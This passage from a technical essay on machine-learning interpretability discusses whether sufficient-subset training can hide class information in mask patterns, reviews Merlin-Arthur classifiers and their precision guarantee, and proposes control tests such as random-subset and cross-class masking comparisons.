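A code could also arise without any training signal for the selection scores. As the shared layers learn to separate the classes, the selected pattern tends to differ between classes, and the faithfulness loss trains the classifier to use that pattern.

The MNIST network trained with black filling retained about 186 pixels on average, far more than a code needs, so training didn't find an efficient code. But training made only two passes through the data, and large subsets can mix a code with real evidence. Black filling shows the mask much more clearly on colour photographs than on MNIST, and BERT's MASK token marks every hidden position. When random words replaced the MASK tokens on IMDB, the share of sufficient subsets fell by more than 20 percentage points. Losing a code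 would cause such a drop, but so would using a filling that was absent from training.

Under robust masking, a code would help the network much less, because the complement still shows the object. A code is still possible in principle, because retained pixels keep their exact values while most others shift. For example, a retained background pixel might be exactly 0 among neighbours at 0.12. An exact attack could disrupt such a code by leaving other pixels unchanged too, which the bound allows, but PGD usually pushes pixels away from their original values. On a black background, the attack-trained MNIST network did little better than guessing. This is some evidence against a code based on position, although the network never trained on black backgrounds.

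In the colour example, black filling hides the colour, so a network can leave it out of the subset only by inferring it from which animal remains visible. An attack of size 0.12 can't turn red into blue, so the network can still read the colour directly when the subset omits it. Encoding is therefore mainly a concern for baseline masking. Robust masking largely avoids it because it hides very little, which is also why its subsets reveal little about where the evidence lies.

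### A hostile choice of features

A different defence is to train the classifier against adversarially selected features. Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, train three programs. Merlin selects features to help a classifier, Arthur, name the correct class. Morgana selects features from the same input to make Arthur name the wrong one. Arthur's input doesn't indicate which program selected the features, and Arthur may answer "don't know".

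In their example, sea and sky appear equally often in pictures of boats and of islands. Without Morgana, Merlin could send the sea for every boat and the sky for every island, and Arthur would always be right. Morgana makes this code fail by sending the sky from a picture of a boat, which Arthur would classify as an island. Arthur then does best to reject both features, so Merlin has to send something that distinguishes a boat from an island. The same attack works against the code for 3 and 8, because Morgana can keep the bottom pixel of a 3.

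Two error rates can be measured on test data. In each of two classes, Arthur fails to name the correct class from Merlin's features at most a share $\epsilon_c$ of the time, and Morgana gets the wrong class out of Arthur at most a share $\epsilon_s$ of the time. The guarantee concerns the *precision* of Merlin's features, which is the average probability that another input containing the same feature belongs to the same class:

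$$\text{precision} \ \ge\ 1-\epsilon_c-\frac{r}{1-\epsilon_c+r/B}, \qquad r=\frac{\kappa\,\epsilon_s}{\alpha}.$$

$B$ is the ratio of the larger class to the smaller. The relative success rate $\alpha$ compares Morgana's ability to find convincing features with Merlin's, on inputs that contain them. The *asymmetric feature correlation* $\kappa$ measures how much a set of features can be concentrated in a few inputs of one class while being spread across many inputs of the other.

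Wäldchen and colleagues use an artificial dataset to show why $\kappa$ matters. One class has six pictures with a different fish in each and one picture with six fruits. The other has six pictures with a different fruit in each and one picture with all six fish. Every fish and every fruit appears once in each class, so each has a precision of only 50%. But if Merlin sends fish for the first class and fruit for the second, Arthur is right on six pictures out of seven, and Morgana can exploit only the six-object picture in each class, so both error rates are 1/7. If $\alpha$ and $B$ equal 1, the formula with the true $\kappa$ of 6 guarantees a precision of at least 36%, which is consistent with the actual 50%. Assuming that $\kappa$ is 1 would raise the guarantee to 71%, which is more than the actual precision.

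The guarantee therefore depends on two numbers that cannot in general be estimated from data, according to *Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2025). Wäldchen and colleagues assume that both stay moderate. In their tests on pairs of MNIST digits, the calculated bound never exceeded the measured precision but became very loose for small masks, which matter most for short explanations. Turan and colleagues add that games over raw pixels are hard to scale, and they let the programs select from a list of recognisable concepts instead.

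Wäldchen and colleagues showed the benefit in a hiring experiment. They trained the classifier, Arthur, on census data to accept only men, let Merlin send one feature, and penalised Merlin for sending the person's sex. When Morgana had no influence on training, Merlin sent education for men and working hours for women, which hid the discrimination. When training required Arthur to resist Morgana at least 90% of the time, Merlin went back to sending sex. A larger penalty stopped Merlin from sending sex, but accuracy fell to 45%, so the classifier no longer discriminated.

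SST's attack changes the values outside a subset that the network selected, while Morgana's attack selects the subset itself without changing any values. Someone could run a Morgana-style search on an SST network trained with black filling, without retraining it. The result would need careful interpretation, because SST has no "don't know" answer and must assign a class even to an ambiguous fragment.

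### What joint training answers, and useful controls

SST's best defense is that its claim is narrower than these objections assume. The same training produces the network and its explanation, the user can state exactly how the complement may change, and anyone can test the result. For robust sufficiency, they can use the verifier queries that Bassan and colleagues describe. How the network came to satisfy the claim doesn't affect whether the claim is true of it. If the claim holds, it can also be useful, because a user who trusts the retained pixels knows that tampering within the bound anywhere else can't change the label.

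This seems right, but it supports only the claim that the retained pixels are sufficient. Other tests are needed to show that a person would recognise those pixels as the reason for the prediction, or that the network used no other part of the image.

The most basic test is to compare the selected subset with random subsets of the same size. Researchers have made a similar comparison for feature scores, and Jethani and colleagues recount that many gradient-based scores were often no better than random ones. The test would be more informative on ImageNet, where about 19% of SST's subsets failed, than on MNIST, where almost none did. The random pixels should also come from places similar to the selected ones, because most of an MNIST image is empty background. One way to do this is to use the positions that the network selected for another image of the same class. If those work equally well,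 the selection isn't specific to the image.

Masking an image with the positions selected for an image of a different class would test for encoding under black filling. If the network consistently classifies a picture of a 3 as an 8 when it is masked with the positions selected for an 8, the positions themselves encode the class. An EVAL-X classifier would provide a second check, but it should be trained on random subsets of varying size. Keeping each MNIST pixel with probability one half gives about 392 pixels, almost always within 50 of that number, so the classifier would never have trained on subsets as small as SST's 186.

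A test of necessity would reverse the usual test by changing the retained pixels and keeping the others fixed. If the prediction doesn't change, those pixels weren't necessary, even though they were sufficient.
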